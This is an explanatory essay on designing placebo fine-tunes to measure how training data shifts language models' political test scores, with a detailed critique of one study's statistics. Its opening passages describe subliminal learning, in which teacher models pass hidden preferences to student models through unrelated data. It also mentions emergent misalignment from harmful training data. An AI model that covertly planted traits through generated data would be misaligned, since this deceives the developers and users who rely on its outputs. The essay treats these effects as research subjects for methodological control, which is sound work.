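*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to double the passes over 100 placebo examples to match 200 political ones. The paper is about how models pick up hidden preferences from data that never mentions them. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers often named the cat as its favorite animal. More distinct sequences strengthened this effect, but extra passes over a small set did not do the same.

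Learning rate and adapter rank also matter. The rank of a LoRA adapter limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained named it 3% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks, but that pattern disappeared when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Although a preference for cats isn't a political stance, a placebo trained at a different rank could clearly have different side effects.

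Both fine-tunes and the test should use the same prompt template, including the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, under a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the test used that prompt, and in 1% when the test used the default prompt for Qwen, the model actually used. If the treated model trains under the test prompt and the placebo trains under another, the placebo's side effects may not appear in the test.

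Answers should have similar lengths, because a model trained on very short answers may also shorten its other replies, as Jo's game-show model did. They should also share a register, or tone and level of formality. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their economics answers in the usual tone of a chatbot, with the same content, the political shift weakened. They also trained one model on food-safety advice written as dry scientific answers and another on accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a judge's scale of credulity about health, the first scored 0.04 and the second 0.59, compared with 0.10 for the base model. Tone may not fully explain the difference, since the wellness answer printed in the paper also includes first-person habits that the scientific one lacks.

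The same model should write both data sets, if possible under similar instructions. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, once with instructions to love a particular animal and once without. Filters removed unfaithful paraphrases and any that contained words linked to the animal. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on paraphrases written under instructions to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy fine-tuned on the neutral paraphrases. The gap was 11 points for eagles and less than 4 for three other animals. Faithful paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins, written under the same instructions to love dolphins, still produced a gap of 18 points.

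Researchers often generate political data by telling a model to be conservative or progressive. If the same model writes the placebo data without that instruction, the net shift includes the effect of any hidden traces the instruction left in the political data. Using a model from a different family than the one being fine-tuned to write both data sets should reduce this problem, because Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

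Finally, the placebo answers should be as opinionated as the political ones. Terry suspected that the sports-team models had mainly learned to express opinions at all. A placebo made of neutral explanations wouldn't teach this, so the net shift would still include its effect. The two datasets should also have the same share of answers that endorse the proposal in the question, because data full of "Yes, they should" could teach a model to agree.

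### Five designs

No single data set matches the political one in everything except politics, so each design removes some explanations and leaves others.

| Placebo data | What cancels | What stays in the net shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated neutral data for the same task | Effects of training as such and of the task format | Effects of the topic, the tone and learning to give opinions |
| The same questions with balanced answers | Effects of the questions, the topic and the format | The effect of taking a side, less any effect of learning to hedge |
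| The same questions answered from the opposite side | Everything the two sides share, including firmness | The contrast between left and right, without a zero point |
| Firm opinions on apolitical subjects | Effects of training, format and learning to give opinions | Any effect of discussing political subjects at all |
| The same text before a change of style | Effects of the content | Effects of the style and of the model that did the rewriting |

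Unrelated neutral data is the easiest to obtain. Kamal and colleagues paired a neutral data set with a political one for each of four tasks, such as summarization. But ready-made data sets rarely match in length, tone or firmness, so a difference between the two fine-tunes could have many causes.

A placebo matches the real fine-tune much more closely if it keeps the same questions and changes only the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly on other subjects. For 12 of their 13 harmful data sets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. Bad behavior hardly increased in the controls. Even with a shared seed, the two models can still differ by chance, because they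 see different answers from the first step.

A near-zero result from such a control can also be a little too reassuring, because the base model would probably have given good answers anyway, so training on them changes the weights little. Balanced answers to political questions have the same weakness when the base model already tends to write them. On an open-weight model, the researcher can check this before training by computing the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, on both data sets. If the loss starts at 1.9 per token for the political answers and 1.1 for the balanced ones, the placebo changes the weights less, and its side effects may be smaller for that reason alone.

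Balanced answers aren't necessarily neutral either. Graham and colleagues' balanced economics model shifted away from its base. If a base model leans left, training it to give both sides equal weight moves it to the right, and subtracting that shift makes a right-wing data set seem less influential than it was.

The control can be a second fine-tune with the opposite political slant, which avoids having to define balance. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes an early version, with a left-wing, a right-wing and a "depolarizing" fine-tune of an OpenAI model. The right-wing one moved right on four political tests, and the depolarizing one ended up closer to the center on average. The paper used them to show that steering a model is easy, but the same set-up works as a control. The training texts for two opposite fine-tunes can be nearly identical in length, vocabulary and firmness.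 As with Terry's pair, however, comparing the two models doesn't show how far either would have moved if its training texts had not been political.

Firm opinions on apolitical subjects can supply the missing zero point, but the subjects must be chosen carefully. Graham and colleagues trained one model on 150 answers about musical taste from a snobbish admirer of classical music. When they asked it open questions about social groups and issues, such as its view of immigrants, a judge rated 7% of its answers extreme. The rate was zero for the base model and for a model trained to enjoy popular music. The first model may have learned what sort of person holds the snob's opinions, so opinions about a subject like envelopes are safer.

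Another option is to shuffle the treated data. *Form, Not Content* (2026), a study of small code models, uses a placebo adapter trained on the same material with its pairs shuffled, which keeps the text but breaks the link between the two parts of each pair. This is less suitable for political data because a right-wing answer about taxes is still right-wing when it follows a question about crime. Training on mismatched pairs also teaches the model to answer incoherently.

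### When apolitical data is politically active

The clearest warning about neutral data comes from the style comparison. A researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then rated the politics of each rewritten excerpt. It rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

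The researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, on the originals, and on a half-and-half mixture, then gave each model the Political Compass Test ten times. The originals serve as the placebo because they cover the same subjects without the style. Training on the rewritten excerpts made the model significantly more authoritarian, and training on the mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction.

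The originals and the tweets also differ in authorship, since Wallace wrote the originals and GPT-4o-mini wrote the tweets. One critic asked whether GPT-4o-mini had passed on hidden traces, as the teacher models with a preference for cats or dolphins did, and whether the result would hold for a pair of models that don't transmit such traces, such as a GPT model and a Qwen model. Hidden traces are probably not the main cause, since they pass best between copies of the same model. A model can also learn without them from a cue as obvious as an imitation of a famous politician. But the original excerpts can't rule out hidden traces.

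A second rewrite by GPT-4o-mini, in the voice of an excited game-show host, would be a better placebo because it would match the first in subject, author and emphasis. Emphasis matters because agreeing with most of the test's social statements counts as conservative, so a model that had only learned to agree emphatically would also look more authoritarian. The researcher cites the model's written explanations as further evidence of a political change, but only balanced items could show how much of the shift was a change of position.

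The experiment also shows the flaw in the neutrality check. A rater asked whether a passage about natural selection is left-wing or right-wing will call it neutral, whatever its style. Asking raters how the author probably votes would have identified most of the rewritten excerpts immediately.

Training a model on plain facts can also have political effects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. A reward model scores text, and developers use it in place of human raters when they train chatbots. The researchers combined four sets of facts with three sizes of Pythia, an open model, and had the resulting reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on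 average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues checked their factual datasets for political content. They found it in about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change, and removed it before training. To test whether wording caused the political lean, they trained a simple model that tracks only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on one of the four sets, so wording doesn't explain most of the result. The lean also varied by topic. The reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on labor unions and renewable energy, but right-leaning ones higher on taxes.

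The study's models learned to prefer true statements, but the same training also taught them to score text at all, and the study has no placebo to separate the two effects. One could be made by training a second model on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that it preferred falsehoods. If that model also favored the left-leaning statements, a preference for truth could not be the reason. Until someone runs that comparison, trivia questions aren't a safe default for a placebo.

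### One placebo or many

Survey researchers have the same difficulty with human subjects. If the treatment group reads a political article, the control group often reads something else, so that both groups read a text. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published experiments and found that researchers used placebos inconsistently. A placebo is supposed to account for nonspecific effects (those of an experiment's incidental features), but researchers often don't know exactly what those effects are. Any single text may also have its own effects. Porter and Velez therefore recommend averaging over many placebos and automating their selection. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 5,000 placebo texts for two experiments with 2,975 participants.

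Eggers and colleagues instead advise removing only the real effect. A placebo tailored in this way controls for side effects that a researcher can name, while a large pool averages out quirks that nobody noticed. But averaging can't remove a trait that all the placebos share, such as a cheerful tone that comes from having one model write them all.

Placebos also cost more in fine-tuning than in surveys. A survey can show every respondent a different text at little extra cost, but each additional placebo model needs its own data, training run and test. Mixing many subjects in one placebo data set costs less than training several models and dilutes the quirks of each subject. However, it makes the placebo more varied than a political data set on a single topic, and it doesn't show how much the choice of subject affects the results.

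Given a fixed number of runs, several subjects are usually a better investment than several runs on one subject. For example, suppose the political scores of placebo models have a standard deviation of 0.2 between subjects and 0.1 between runs on the same subject. As an estimate of the typical placebo's score, the average of four runs has a standard error of

√(0.2² + 0.1²/4) = 0.21 with one subject

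√((0.2² + 0.1²)/4) = 0.11 with four subjects.

Nief and colleagues found that, for hidden preferences, the random seed used to generate the number sequences mattered much more than the training seed. Data sets may not vary more than runs in other set-ups, so this needs to be checked for each one.

A researcher who uses several placebos should report each one's shift as well as the average. *Form, Not Content* attributes an improvement to the content of the training data only if the genuine version beats every control, and this strict rule is also useful here. If a political fine-tune moves further than the average placebo but not as far as the placebo about envelopes, the evidence that the political content had an effect is weak.

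### What to buy first

The best combination depends on the claim.

| Research question | Placebos to combine |
| --- | --- |
| Does right-wing data move the model to the right? | An opposite twin, and firm opinions on an apolitical subject |
| Does an ordinary workplace data set carry a political slant? | Balanced answers to the same questions, and firm workplace advice without a political side |
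| Does a writing style carry politics? | A plain paraphrase and a second vivid style, both by the model that wrote the first style |
| Do hidden traces of the generating model carry politics? | Apolitical text from the same model with and without political instructions, and a base model from another family |

A researcher who can run only one extra fine-tune for the first question should choose the opposite twin. It shares more with the treated data than any other placebo, and it directly tests whether the direction of the content matters. If both twins move the same way by the same amount, as Terry's did on many questions, the claim about direction fails, whatever other placebos show.

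Once one model has been trained on the data set and another on its opposite, the next fine-tune should use firm apolitical opinions, to show how much both models' stances would have shifted without political content. After that, a second apolitical subject is more useful than another run on the first. If the data set has no natural opposite, as with workplace advice, the fine-tune on apolitical opinions should come first. Most studies can leave balanced answers until later, because they are hard to write and can themselves shift the model's stance.

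Researchers can screen candidate data sets with prompts before training on them. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the base model's system prompt and found that this gave an inexpensive preview of the direction in which fine-tuning would shift the model. Fine-tuning sometimes produced large shifts where the prompted examples had produced none, so the preview can rule out a data set as a placebo but can't confirm that it is suitable. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt for having a language model read an entire data set and predict how training on it would change behavior, even on unrelated questions. The predictions could include an unwanted persona or political association that a search for political keywords would miss.

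### A placebo for 200 political examples

Suppose the political data set consists of 200 questions about immigration, each with a firm right-wing answer. The placebo below has equally firm answers about stationery. The counts and lengths are invented; in a real specification, they would come from the political data.

| Feature | Political data | Placebo data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | 200 different questions on 10 immigration issues | 200 different questions on 10 kinds of stationery |
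| Question form | 120 begin with "Should", 80 with "What do you think of" | The same counts |
| Answer length | 160 tokens on average, 32,000 in total | Each answer within 10% of its political partner |
| Firmness | Every answer takes a side, without disclaimers | The same |
| Agreement | 110 answers endorse the proposal in the question | The same number |
| Register | Measured newspaper prose | The same |
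| Generating model | A model from another family, told to write as a columnist who wants stricter immigration rules | The same model and settings, told to write as a columnist with firm views on stationery |
| Training | 4 passes, one example per step, 800 steps | The same steps, learning rate, adapter rank and system prompt |

The researcher writes the placebo by pairing each political question with a nonpolitical one of the same form. "Should employers check the status of every new worker?" might become "Should offices put a return address on every envelope?" If the political answer recommends a strict rule, citing costs and fairness, the placebo answer can do the same. But if the placebo answers always prefer strict rules, the model could learn a general preference for order, which has political associations. Half the placebo answers should therefore favor a common rule and half should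 leave the choice to individuals, even if the political answers are less evenly divided.

Stationery also doesn't overlap with a battery whose apolitical controls are about round tables and warehouse shelves, as long as no placebo question is about labelling things with letters or numbers.

Before training, the researcher has people from both political sides read a sample of the text and guess how the author votes. The researcher also runs the political battery on the base model with a few placebo examples in the prompt. The training loss on the two data sets should start at a similar level. If the stationery answers are much more predictable, having them argue for less obvious choices will make them harder to predict.

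After training, the placebo model should answer new questions about stationery as firmly as the treated model answers new questions about immigration. If it still responds that it has no preferences, it has not learned to take firm positions, and its political scores provide little evidence about the effect of learning to do so. Researchers can legitimately rebuild the placebo for that reason, but not because its political scores shifted, since replacing every placebo whose scores shifted would be another form of null-hacking.

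## What neutral fine-tunes did to political test scores

Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four models on neutral and on political data, gave every model the same two political tests, and concluded that the political content of the data made no difference. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because most of the direct comparisons between neutral and political fine-tunes in their appendix show a significant difference.

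### Thirty-six models and two tests

The four models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Gemma 3 4B, are open-weight chat models. The researchers compressed their weights to 4 bits to save memory. For each of four tasks, they chose a neutral data set and a political one.

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled by sentiment | News articles, labelled by political leaning |
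| Conversation | General conversations | US voters' conversations with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarization | Summaries of scientific papers | Summaries of political news |

Each base model therefore had eight fine-tunes, all trained with a rank-16 LoRA adapter for two to four passes over the data. The 36 models took the Political Compass Test and 8 Values, an online quiz that gives percentage scores for equality, nation, liberty and tradition. Ten prompts varied the instruction, for example by asking the model to choose an option or to say how it felt about the statement. Three decoding settings, which control how the software picks words from the model's probabilities, each had two values. This gave 80 conditions per model and 2,880 planned results per test, of which 2,693 were usable for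 the Compass and 2,704 for 8 Values.

When the researchers pooled all the fine-tunes of each model, their Compass scores differed significantly from the base model's on both axes, except for Falcon's economic score. Fine-tuning Falcon on mathematics moved that score 1.12 points to the right, and fine-tuning it on political question answering moved the score 0.58 points to the left, so the average hardly changed.

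The paper then compares each fine-tune with its base model separately. The table uses these pairwise results to count the tasks with a significant Compass shift (p < 0.05). The paper doesn't explain why the results leave out Mistral's question-answering models.

| Model | Social, neutral data | Social, political data | Economic, neutral data | Economic, political data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
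| Gemma | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Falcon | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mistral | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Two percentages in the paper's summary table don't match its pairwise results. The table lists 75% for Llama's neutral fine-tunes on the economic axis, which should be 100%, and 75% for Falcon's political fine-tunes on the social axis, which should be 50%.

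Neutral data shifted the score in 25 of 30 cases and political data in 21. On 8 Values, political data shifted the score more often, in 52 of 64 cases compared with 45 for neutral data. Kamal and colleagues concluded from such counts that models' scores change regardless of the content they are trained on.

### Two significant shifts can still differ

The counts can't support that conclusion, because a test against the base model only checks whether a shift differs from zero. Two fine-tunes can both shift significantly but by different amounts or in opposite directions. Mistral moved 2.10 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis after training on general conversations, and 0.54 points towards the libertarian end after training on political ones. Both shifts are significant, so both count as "changed", although the two models ended up 2.63 points apart.

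Gemma's economic score moved in three of four tasks with both the neutral and the political data, but not the same three. It did not move in classification with the neutral data or in conversation with the political data.

Kamal and colleagues also compared the neutral fine-tunes with the political ones, using the Games-Howell test, which compares pairs of averages when some groups vary more than others. The neutral and political models differed significantly in 25 of 30 comparisons on the Compass and 46 of 64 on 8 Values. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, 22 of the 30 Compass comparisons remain significant.

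The next table gives the net shift, which is the political model's score minus the neutral model's. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right or towards authority. An asterisk marks a difference that is not significant at the 5% level.

| Axis and task | Gemma | Llama | Falcon | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social, classification | +2.35 | +1.59 | +0.23 | +1.59 |
| Social, summarization | +1.31 | +0.47 | +0.13* | −1.30 |
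| Social, conversation | +1.13 | −2.25 | −1.04 | −2.63 |
| Social, question answering | −0.17* | −2.29 | −0.48 | missing |
| Economic, classification | −1.50 | +1.98 | −0.41 | +2.87 |
| Economic, summarization | −1.38 | +0.44* | +0.85 | −1.92 |
| Economic, conversation | +0.26* | −2.10 | +0.37* | −1.74 |
| Economic, question answering | −1.46 | −2.80 | −1.70 | missing |

The paper itself prints its differences with the opposite sign, as base minus fine-tuned. It doesn't state this convention, but only this reading fits its separate counts of leftward and rightward answers. Its figure of −4.28 for Mistral's economic score after training on science summaries therefore means the score moved 4.28 points to the right.

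Some rows of the table are consistent across models. All four models were more authoritarian after training on news classification than after training on film reviews. The three models with results for question answering were further left economically after the political data than after mathematics. But the direction of the shift varies between rows, and the 15 social net shifts average only −0.09, although 13 are significant. Pooling the tasks would have hidden almost all of these shifts.

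Political data didn't reliably move the models further from base than neutral data did. Ignoring direction, the average shift from base was 1.04 points for neutral data and 1.12 for political data, and the neutral fine-tune moved further in 13 of the 30 cases. The average gap between the neutral and political models was 1.36 points, larger than either shift.

The effect of neutral data relative to political data varied by task, even within one model. When Mistral was fine-tuned on summarization, its economic score moved 4.28 points to the right with neutral data and 2.36 with political data. With classification, the score shifted by 0.43 points with neutral data and 3.29 with political data, possibly because Mistral had less to learn from the neutral set. It already classified 93% of the neutral film reviews correctly before training and did not improve, while its accuracy on the political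 news articles rose from 44% to 85%.

The other three models classified only 51% to 56% of the news articles correctly after training, up from 39% to 44%. They had not learned much from the political data, so a small political effect in these models would be weak evidence of how much such data can shift a model's political stance.

### The answers behind the scores

Kamal and colleagues also compared individual Compass answers before and after fine-tuning, under the same prompt and settings. Mistral changed 60% of its answers, Llama 42%, Gemma 33% and Falcon 27%.

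The share of answers that Llama changed averaged 41% across the neutral data sets and 43% across the political ones, but the direction of the changes differed. After general conversations, 72% of the changes were to the right, and after political conversations, 74% were to the left. For question answering, 53% of the changes were to the right after mathematics, compared with 27% after political sessions. The paper notes that neutral data generally moved Llama in the opposite direction to political data, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that content does not matter. Falcon's results support that conclusion better, since about three quarters of its changes were to the left after either kind of conversation.

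### Why the differences may not be political

A significant difference between a neutral and a political fine-tune shows that the two models answer differently, but it doesn't show that politics is the reason. Kamal and colleagues matched the data sets by task but not by length or style, and mathematics problems differ from political questions in many ways besides their political content.

Most of the political data also had no single slant. The news set contained left-wing, right-wing and centrist articles, and the model's task was to name the leaning, which doesn't require it to adopt one. Without a predicted direction of change, almost any pattern of shifts is compatible with political learning. Graham and colleagues trained on answers with a known slant, so they could check whether left-trained and right-trained models diverged. The models did, even when choosing between "left" and "right"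 as literal directions. The left-trained models picked "right" 36% to 38% of the time and the right-trained ones 47% to 49%, compared with 44.5% for the base model.

The political conversations are a partial exception, because Kamal and colleagues say they reduced voters' support for the right. Fine-tuning on them did leave three of the four models more libertarian than fine-tuning on general conversations. For Mistral, though, 2.10 points of the 2.63-point difference come from the neutral model becoming more authoritarian. A researcher who reports only the difference will not notice when most of a large net shift comes from the placebo.

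Loss of coherence could also explain many of the results. All 14 economic shifts of Llama and Mistral were to the right, regardless of the fine-tuning data. If both models started on the left, as most chat models do, partly random answers would move their scores right, toward the center. If Mistral started near −4, as an earlier version did under one of Röttger and colleagues' wordings, entirely random answers would move it about 4 points to the right, close to the 4.28-point shift after fine-tuning on science summaries.

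The number of changed answers fits this explanation. With four options, an answer picked at random differs from the old one 75% of the time, so Mistral's rate of 60% would result if 80% of its answers had become random and the rest had stayed the same. A real change of position could also produce that rate, and the study had no factual control questions to distinguish the two.

Scores on the training tasks don't establish that the neutral fine-tunes left the models' abilities intact. The main text says that fine-tuned models did better on all data sets, but the appendix says only that most did. On mathematics, the answers of Gemma, Falcon and Mistral overlapped less with the reference answers after training than before, though overlap is a crude way to grade mathematics. On 8 Values, fine-tuning Mistral on mathematics lowered its equality score by 20.6 percentage points and raised its tradition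 score by 16.9, while fine-tuning it on political question answering lowered equality by 4.7 points and tradition by 10.3.

Agreement bias is a more plausible explanation on the social axis than on the economic one. In the scoring that *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed, agreement counts as authoritarian on 31 of the 43 social statements but as right-wing on only 9 of the 18 economic ones. The bias could account for the effect of news-classification fine-tuning on social scores in all four models, but Mistral's large economic shifts need another explanation.

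Gemma's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. When *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested the same model without fine-tuning, its most likely answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction on 56% of the economic statements and 57% of the social ones, little more than the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma therefore leaned only weakly to the libertarian left before fine-tuning, at least across that study's prompts and languages, so small disturbances could have moved its score.

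### What the p-values measure

Many of the paper's p-values are below one in a trillion, but they apply to individual trained models, because the main experiment trained only one model per data set. The 80 results for each model show how its score varies with prompts and decoding settings. They can't show how much the score would vary if the model were retrained on the same data, which is the variation that matters for a claim about the data.

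The 80 measurements of a single model are also partly redundant. On 8 Values, changing the temperature or the top-k setting (two controls on random word choice) did not change the average scores of Falcon and Mistral beyond rounding error. That leaves only 20 distinct conditions, from ten prompts and two values of the remaining setting. If the same was true after fine-tuning, treating the 80 results as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(80/20) = 2. Most of the larger differences would still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but the borderline ones might not be.

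The researchers justified the single runs by reporting that results did not vary significantly when they trained each model on the science summaries with three random seeds. But they compared the quality of the summaries, not the political scores, and two models that summarize equally well can still answer questions about abortion or taxes differently.

Summary quality also sometimes varied between seeds. Falcon's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 0.20 with one seed and 0.48 and 0.46 with the others. The researchers used the low-scoring seed for the rest of their fine-tunes. That seed had scored 0.445 in the paper's first version, from June 2025, so either the training run or the scoring must have changed. Falcon's result for science summaries may therefore come from an unusual run.

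A further check with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, suggests that the direction of a shift can be unstable. Kamal and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with 4-bit and full-precision weights and describe the results as consistent. Fine-tuning did produce significant shifts in both versions, but fine-tuning on film reviews moved the 4-bit model 3.78 points towards the libertarian end and the full-precision model 4.11 points towards the authoritarian end. Precision alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that it mattered less than any other factor in its four largest models. Precision may matter more in a model this small, or the two training runs may have diverged by chance.

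Discarding the 187 incomplete Compass tests probably hides some of the damage from fine-tuning, and it can also create a shift in the average score. Suppose a base model scores 1 under one prompt and 3 under another, for an average of 2. If a fine-tune leaves the second score unchanged but stops the model from completing the test under the first prompt, the average becomes 3. Prompts strongly affected most of the scores, so losing more tests under some prompts than others could distort the averages.

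### What the study establishes

The study's most useful result holds despite these problems. A shift from the base model's score on such a test is not by itself evidence of political learning. Training on film reviews, mathematics, general conversations and scientific papers moved the scores of four different models, sometimes by more than 4 points on a 20-point scale. Even if these shifts came from random answers or a single unlucky run, the same things could shift the score of a political fine-tune.

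The neutral results can also serve as a rough comparison for studies without a placebo. Half of the neutral economic shifts were larger than about 0.6 points, and 4 of the 15 were larger than 2 points. A 1-point shift after training a model of this size on political text would therefore be unremarkable. The comparison probably doesn't apply to much larger models or other training methods.

Kamal and colleagues question whether the tests measure political bias in models at all. They argue that people don't change their political answers after reading mathematical formulas, whereas the models did. This shows that a model's score can change for reasons that wouldn't change a person's, but the new score may still be meaningful, because a model trained on mathematics might also give its users different political answers. Testing that would require open-ended questions and repeated sampling alongside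 the questionnaire.

No replication of the fine-tuning experiment appears to have come out by December 2026. *Navigating the digital spectrum* cites the study and examines the same test in much more detail, but it changes the models' prompts and numerical precision rather than training them. Results from Terry's sports-team models support the general warning, since their political answers also changed after training on data without political content. But it is still unknown whether political text affects these four models differently from neutral text of the same length and style.

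## Calculating the shift net of the controls

Two subtractions combine the scores from the base model, a placebo and the treated model into one estimate of the political data's effect. The example here is invented and uses a five-point scale, with reverse-keyed items flipped so that higher scores are further right. Each apolitical item is scored in the same direction as its political partner.

| Items | Base | Placebo | Treated |
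| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Apolitical | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

### Two subtractions

On the political items, the treated model's raw shift is 0.9 and the placebo's is 0.4. The net shift is the difference between them:

(treated − base) − (placebo − base) = treated − placebo

(3.4 − 2.5) − (2.9 − 2.5) = 3.4 − 2.9 = 0.5.

The base model's score cancels when the placebo's shift is subtracted from the treated model's, but the researcher still needs it to interpret the result. If the base had scored 2.9, the placebo would not have moved. If it had scored 3.4, the treated model would not have moved and the placebo would have moved 0.5 points to the left. The net shift would be 0.5 points in both cases, the same as with the actual base score.

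A placebo fine-tune that stays near the base model may have taught it very little, perhaps because the training answers resemble what the base model would have written. Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in two instruction data sets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the same model fine-tuned on the original answers.

The net shift can also contain side effects that only the treated model has, for example because its training answers were more emphatic. Apolitical items help to remove these. As before, S is the real change in stance, and A and A′ are the artifact's effects on the political and apolitical items, but here they include only what the placebo failed to cancel. Leaving out noise,

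net shift on political items = S + A

treated − placebo on apolitical items = A′

double contrast = S + A − A′.

In the example, the double contrast is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. It equals S only if the artifact moves both sets of items equally.

### If the artifact moves the two sets unequally

*On Negative Outcome Control of Unobserved Confounding as a Generalization of Difference-in-Differences* (Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) connects this kind of subtraction to difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics that compares the changes in two groups over time. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call the required assumption "additive equi-confounding" and warn that it is especially likely to fail when the two outcomes have different scales. Giving the apolitical items the same answer options as the political ones helps, but doesn't guarantee that both sets of items move equally.

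The researcher can calculate how much it would matter if the artifact affected the apolitical and political items unequally. Let q be A′/A, the artifact's effect on the apolitical items divided by its effect on the political ones. The apolitical items differ by 0.1 and the political items by 0.5, so the artifact contributes 0.1/q to the political difference, and the political effect is 0.5 − 0.1/q.

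| q | Artifact in the political score | Political effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the 0.1 is accurate, the artifact would have to move the political items five times as far as the apolitical ones to explain the whole net shift.

The placebo gives a rough estimate of q. Its data carry no political signal, so its shifts of 0.4 on the political items and 0.3 on the apolitical ones should both be side effects. These shifts suggest a q of about 0.75 and a political effect of 0.37. The estimate is rough because the artifact specific to the treated model may have a different cause. With several artifacts, the errors are summed, so they can cancel if one artifact moves the controls too little and another moves them too much.

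The first subtraction (treated minus placebo) is easier to justify than the second (political minus apolitical). In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) examine when a comparison of changes is valid for one version of an outcome, such as wages, but not for another, such as the logarithm of wages. Random assignment removes this problem because the two groups would have had the same outcomes without the treatment. Treated and placebo models nearly meet this condition because they start as copies of one base model. Political and apolitical questions differ from the start, so the difference between their shifts can depend on the scale used.

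### Ceilings, near-certain answers and log-odds

The scale matters most when some agreement rates are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the placebo agrees with the political statements 50% of the time and the treated model 70%. For the apolitical statements, the rates are 90% and 94%. In percentage points, the double contrast is 20 − 4 = 16. But agreement with the apolitical statements could have risen by at most 10 points.

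Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, have no such ceiling. On this scale, agreement rises by 0.85 on the political items and by 0.55 on the apolitical ones, a difference of about 0.29. An artifact of 0.55 would by itself raise agreement with the political statements from 50% to 63.5%. That leaves 6.5 points to attribute to the political content, instead of 16.

Log-odds are the right scale if the artifact multiplies the odds of agreeing by the same factor on every item, as a general readiness to agree might. They don't suit random answering, because the shift in log-odds then depends on where the item started. If a model answers "agree" or "disagree" at random 10% of the time, an item that started at 50% stays there, while one that started at 99% falls to 94%, a drop of 1.8 in log-odds.

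Sampled answers cause a further problem if the model agrees every time, because the log-odds are then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both agreements and disagreements. This gives log-odds of 4.6 for 50 agreements out of 50 and 6.9 for 500 out of 500, so the value depends on how often the researcher asked. Reading the token probabilities avoids this, as long as the first token matches the written answer.

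Near-certain answers are common. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer survey questions as various personas, 50 times for each combination of persona and question. In 57% of the combinations the answer was the same every time, and in 80% it was the same in more than 90% of the calls. When they asked the model to draw from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, the log-odds between its two likeliest answers exceeded 14 on some tasks, which is odds of more than a million to one. A modest artifact would have no visible effect on such an item. The researcher should therefore calculate the double contrast on both scales and, if the results disagree, restrict it to items with similar starting probabilities.

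### Why the training run is the unit

The claim that political data move a base model to the right is about the usual effect of training on those data, so each training run is one observation. More prompts or sampled answers only measure the same trained model more precisely.

Suppose the researcher trains five treated and five placebo models with different seeds, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the net shift is

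√(0.15²/5 + 0.15²/5) ≈ 0.095.

With ten models in two groups, the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors either way, from 0.28 to 0.72.

Now suppose the researcher trains only one model of each kind and collects 1,000 answers from each, with a standard deviation of 1 between answers. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of √(1/1000 + 1/1000) = 0.045. But two training runs on the same data would differ randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2 = 0.21. At the 5% level, the researcher would find a "significant" difference between two such runs about 68% of the time. Testing each model under 80 conditions, as Kamal and colleagues did, can't solve this problem, and neither can asking a model the same question 50 times if its answer never changes.

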